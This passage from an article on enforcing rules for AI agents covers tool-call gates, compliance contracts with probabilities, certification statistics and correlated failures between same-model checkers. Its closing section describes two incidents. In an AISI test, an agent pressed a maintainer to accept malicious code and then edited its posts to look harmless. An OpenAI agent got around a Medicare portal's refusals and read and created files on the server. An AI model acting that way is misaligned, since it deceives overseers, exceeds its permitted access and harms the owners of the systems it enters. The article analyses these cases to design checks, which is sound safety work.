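g(tool, arguments, database) → {allow, reject}

A gate calls no model and changes nothing. The first gate to reject a call stops it, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids false refusals in an experiment, but a gate on refunds should block the call if it crashes.

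With four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. The 95% interval for this gain is wide, from 4 to 21 points. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a repeat with 750 runs and new random seeds, the overall success rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

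The agent also became more consistent. Averaged over the tasks, the chance that it would succeed five times out of five rose from 8% without gates to 26% with them. This matters to a company because a customer gets only one run, and nobody has a reason to try again after a silent failure.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without gates handled this correctly in at most one run out of 16, and agents with gates did so in all 16. The gate used the data in the booking and not the customer's claims.

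Reddy and colleagues then audited five gates, the four above and one that they had left out of the final set. They counted a block as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids that change:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocks that were right | Change in success if removed from the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible tickets | 161 | 161 | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 points |
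| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 points |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 points |
| Basic economy rule (left out of the four) | 18 | 15 | +6 points |

Overall, the gates were right in 257 of 320 blocks (80%), but the baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time. A company that tracks only an overall refusal rate could miss a problem like this, so it should count mistaken refusals separately for each rule.

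The last column shows that removing any gate except the first raised the success rate, even the passenger gate, which made no mistakes. Some of these small changes may be noise, but a correct block also doesn't necessarily help, because the agent still has to find another way to finish. In one task, the agent failed all five runs because it kept running into the same rejection.

In some domains, the gates also had little or nothing to fix. The retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse most forbidden changes, and successful runs there fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 when gates were added. Much of that drop came from a badly written gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a benchmark for function calling, a gate that checked the form of each call never fired in 200 cases. If a payment provider already rejects refunds larger than the original payment, duplicating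 that rule in a gate adds little and can introduce a bug.

The gates also appear to help stronger models, though there is less evidence for this. GPT-5.2's score rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the interval for the gain almost reaches zero and the experiment was run only once. Results got worse on three tasks in which a gate fired.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks chosen because they had many violations of this kind, GPT-4o mini gained 30 points instead of 12. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, and they didn't try stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt. Part of the gain may come from the reasons that the gates return, which tell the agent what to do differently. Reddy and colleagues didn't measure delay or reviewer time. The delay is probably small, since a gate only reads a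 few records, but a business that sends refusals to a person has to time those reviews itself.

### Compliance with a probability attached

Success rates on a benchmark don't tell a manager what to demand of an agent in live use. Bhardwaj proposes a definition for this, called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard rules that hold at step t of a session, and C_soft(t) the share of soft rules. An agent satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions held at the start,

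P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

The first line means that, with probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session. The second means that, with probability at least p, whenever the agent breaks more than a fraction δ of the soft rules, it returns to δ or below within k steps.

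If the refund agent has ten soft rules, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, it may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at step 12, at least one of them must hold again by step 15, or by step 13 if the session ends there.

The 99% standard applies to a whole session, so it is stricter than 99% per step. If steps fail independently, a 20-step session needs about 99.95% compliance at each step. The standard may still be too lax for a busy shop. With 2,000 sessions a day, an agent that exactly meets it breaks a hard rule in 20 of them on average. The definition also ignores severity, so a refund $1 over the limit counts the same as one $5,000 over.

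Bhardwaj uses a simple model to show the value of recovery. If each step complies with probability q and recovery from a violation works with probability r, then over T steps

P[every violation recovered] ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, this gives 95%, while the chance of a session with no violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Recovery doesn't make violations rarer in this model, so about 63% of sessions still contain at least one. Recovery is enough if the violation is an unprofessional tone that the agent corrects in its next message, but not if it is a payment to the wrong person.

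Bhardwaj's tests covered 1,980 sessions with seven models. The agents complied with 88% to 100% of hard constraints, and the checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. Since the software logged hard violations without stopping them, the compliance rate measures how well the models obeyed, not how much the checks prevented. The tests also found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues later conceded that an agent with no detector can't report any violations, so this comparison shows the value of having any detector.

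### What 300 clean runs prove

A shop that demands p = 0.99 has to test for it. Suppose it runs the agent 300 times and finds no violation. If each run has probability v of a violation, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − v)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one violation more than 95% of the time. So the clean record is consistent with a rate of zero and with a rate of nearly 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs:

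| Clean runs, no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point about their own simulations, where 0 out of 200 would still leave a bound of 1.8%. (Theirs is a little higher than 3 ÷ 200 because they use a two-sided interval.)

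The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble live use. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario determines the outcome, the shop has only 30 independent results and a bound of 9.5%. A random sample of past customers also won't represent an attacker who looks for the agent's weak points. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents that they tested, so a shop that upgrades its model has to repeat the tests.

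The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. A team that watches a dashboard and stops when the result looks good will certify too many bad agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that allows constant watching. Here is a version for a shop that wants to show a violation rate below 1% and hopes for 0.1%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each clean run, multiply the score by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, which is about 1.009.
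3. After each violation, multiply it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, which is 0.1.
4. Certify the agent if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true violation rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it. An agent with a perfect record needs 332 runs to be certified instead of 299. After one violation, it needs about 254 more clean runs. When Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 streams of results from a system exactly at the limit, no setting of the test wrongly certified more than 4.7% of them.

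A fixed rule such as the $500 customer limit doesn't depend on this kind of evidence. If every refund passes through an atomic check, Hoare's loop argument shows that the limit holds for every possible sequence of calls, including those that no test contains. Tests are still needed to check the argument's assumptions, such as that the ledger includes every refund.

### The same model as a second checker

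Suppose the refund agent misjudges 5% of damage claims, and the shop adds a second model that misses 5% of errors. If the two fail independently, only 0.25% of claims go wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested that independence assumption in their handoff experiment, which covered 18,000 missions. Ordinary code scored both agents, so no model judged the results.

The first agent always used Mistral Small. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same company in another 6,000, and a model from a different company in the rest. The 90% overlap for two copies of Mistral Small comes from the first group, where both agents failed in 2,177 of the 2,418 missions in which either did. The counts for all three groups show more than the overlap does:

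| Second agent's model | Both failed, where either did | Second succeeded where the first failed | Second failed where the first succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 90.0% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 73.6% | 2.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 79.4% | 12.7% | 6.0% |

The second copy of Mistral Small succeeded in 8% of the missions that the first one failed, compared with the 63% expected if their failures had been independent. If a reviewer behaved the same way, it would miss 92% of the agent's errors, and 4.6% of the damage claims would go wrong instead of 0.25%.

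Ministral 8B has the lowest overlap in the table, yet it would be the worst replacement. Its overlap is low mainly because it failed 757 missions on its own, not because it succeeded where Mistral Small failed. The third column is therefore a better guide than the second for choosing a second checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that sharing a model consistently increased the association between failures, but sharing only a company had no consistent effect. They tested one substitute of each kind, and the substitutes also differed in ability, so this is weak evidence for any purchasing policy.

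The second agent was continuing the first one's work, not reviewing it, and checking a finished answer may be easier than producing one. So 92% is not an estimate of the share of errors a same-model reviewer would miss. But the shop has no reason to assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. It should measure the reviewer's miss rate by giving it errors that the shop's own agent has made.

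It is uncertain whether this applies to stronger models. In a smaller group of 1,901 missions, xAI's Grok 4.5 went first and failed only 33. Mistral Small then failed the same 33. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against reading much into so few cases.

The experiment also didn't measure how often deterministic checks fail along with an agent. A deterministic check, such as comparing $540 with $500, doesn't share the model's blind spots, which is a good reason to use one where a rule allows it. But the agent and the check can still fail together for other reasons. If both read an out-of-date ledger, both will accept the third $180 refund. They can also fail together if the same model drafts the refund rule and runs the agent, since it may misread the policy the same way both times.

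### Two incidents, and the assertions that might have fired

After an incident, it is easier to write a rule that would have stopped it than to determine whether software would have had the data to evaluate the rule and how much legitimate work the rule would have blocked.

In AISI's July 2026 test, one agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, so AISI could have used an assertion that still allowed downloads, such as "the run submits content only to the simulated network". The enforcement point would have needed the addresses of the test systems and a way to tell downloads from submissions. This rule could have stopped the agent's first message to the maintainer, whatever name the agent used.

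AISI would have needed exceptions to the rule for web searches, which also submit text, and for downloads that require a form. An agent might have exploited those exceptions. A second assertion, that an agent may not edit what it has already published, could have fired when the agent changed its earlier activity to look harmless. Checking this requires a list of the agent's posts kept outside the agent's control, and the assertion would also stop an agent from correcting a typo. Nobody knows how many of the 122 runs would have needed a legitimate action that these rules forbid.

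In the second incident, in June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to the documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the portal had refused the agent, which found a way around the refusals.

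A list of permitted websites would probably not have helped, since researchers use this portal for exactly such questions. Other assertions might have:

| Assertion | Data it needs | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| After a service refuses access, the run sends it nothing more without approval | The service's responses, kept for the whole run | Refusals are routine on the web, so the rule could stop much harmless research |
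| The run changes nothing on outside systems | The effect of each request on the remote server | OpenAI's software has the request but may not be able to tell its effect |
| The portal returns only published tables | A catalogue of what is public | Only the portal's operator can install it, and it must cover every route to the files |
| A person reviews any run that continues after a refusal, within a day | A complete trace that the agent can't edit | There may be far too many such runs |

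The first is a precondition on the next request, and it fits the reported facts best. With this precondition, the refusal rate matters because OpenAI would have to approve or abandon every research task in which the agent meets a refusal, even if that is one task in five. A narrower rule could let the agent read other public pages on the site and forbid only further attempts to reach what the site has refused. Software would then need to work out whether two requests have the same aim, which requires interpreting them rather than comparing two values.

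The third assertion is a check at the service, so it would have protected the portal from every caller, not just OpenAI's agent. The government's systems had not detected the access, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI did have records, because it later found the incident in them. By 12 August, 54 days after the event, its security team had documented the case in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an address for public tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

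A postcondition with a deadline could have covered this part too. "We sent a warning within three days of finding the problem" would have failed on 15 August. "The owner of the system has acknowledged the warning" is even better, because an email can go unread. The government's later review recommended mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines, according to *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report by Știrile ProTV that draws on the BBC.

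The public accounts of the Medicare case don't establish which checks surrounded the agent, whether any fired, or in what form the agent received the portal's refusals. Without knowing that form, outsiders can't tell whether the first assertion would have detected the refusals. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but it relied on its own review, and Australia's forensic investigation was still under way when the government announced the breach.
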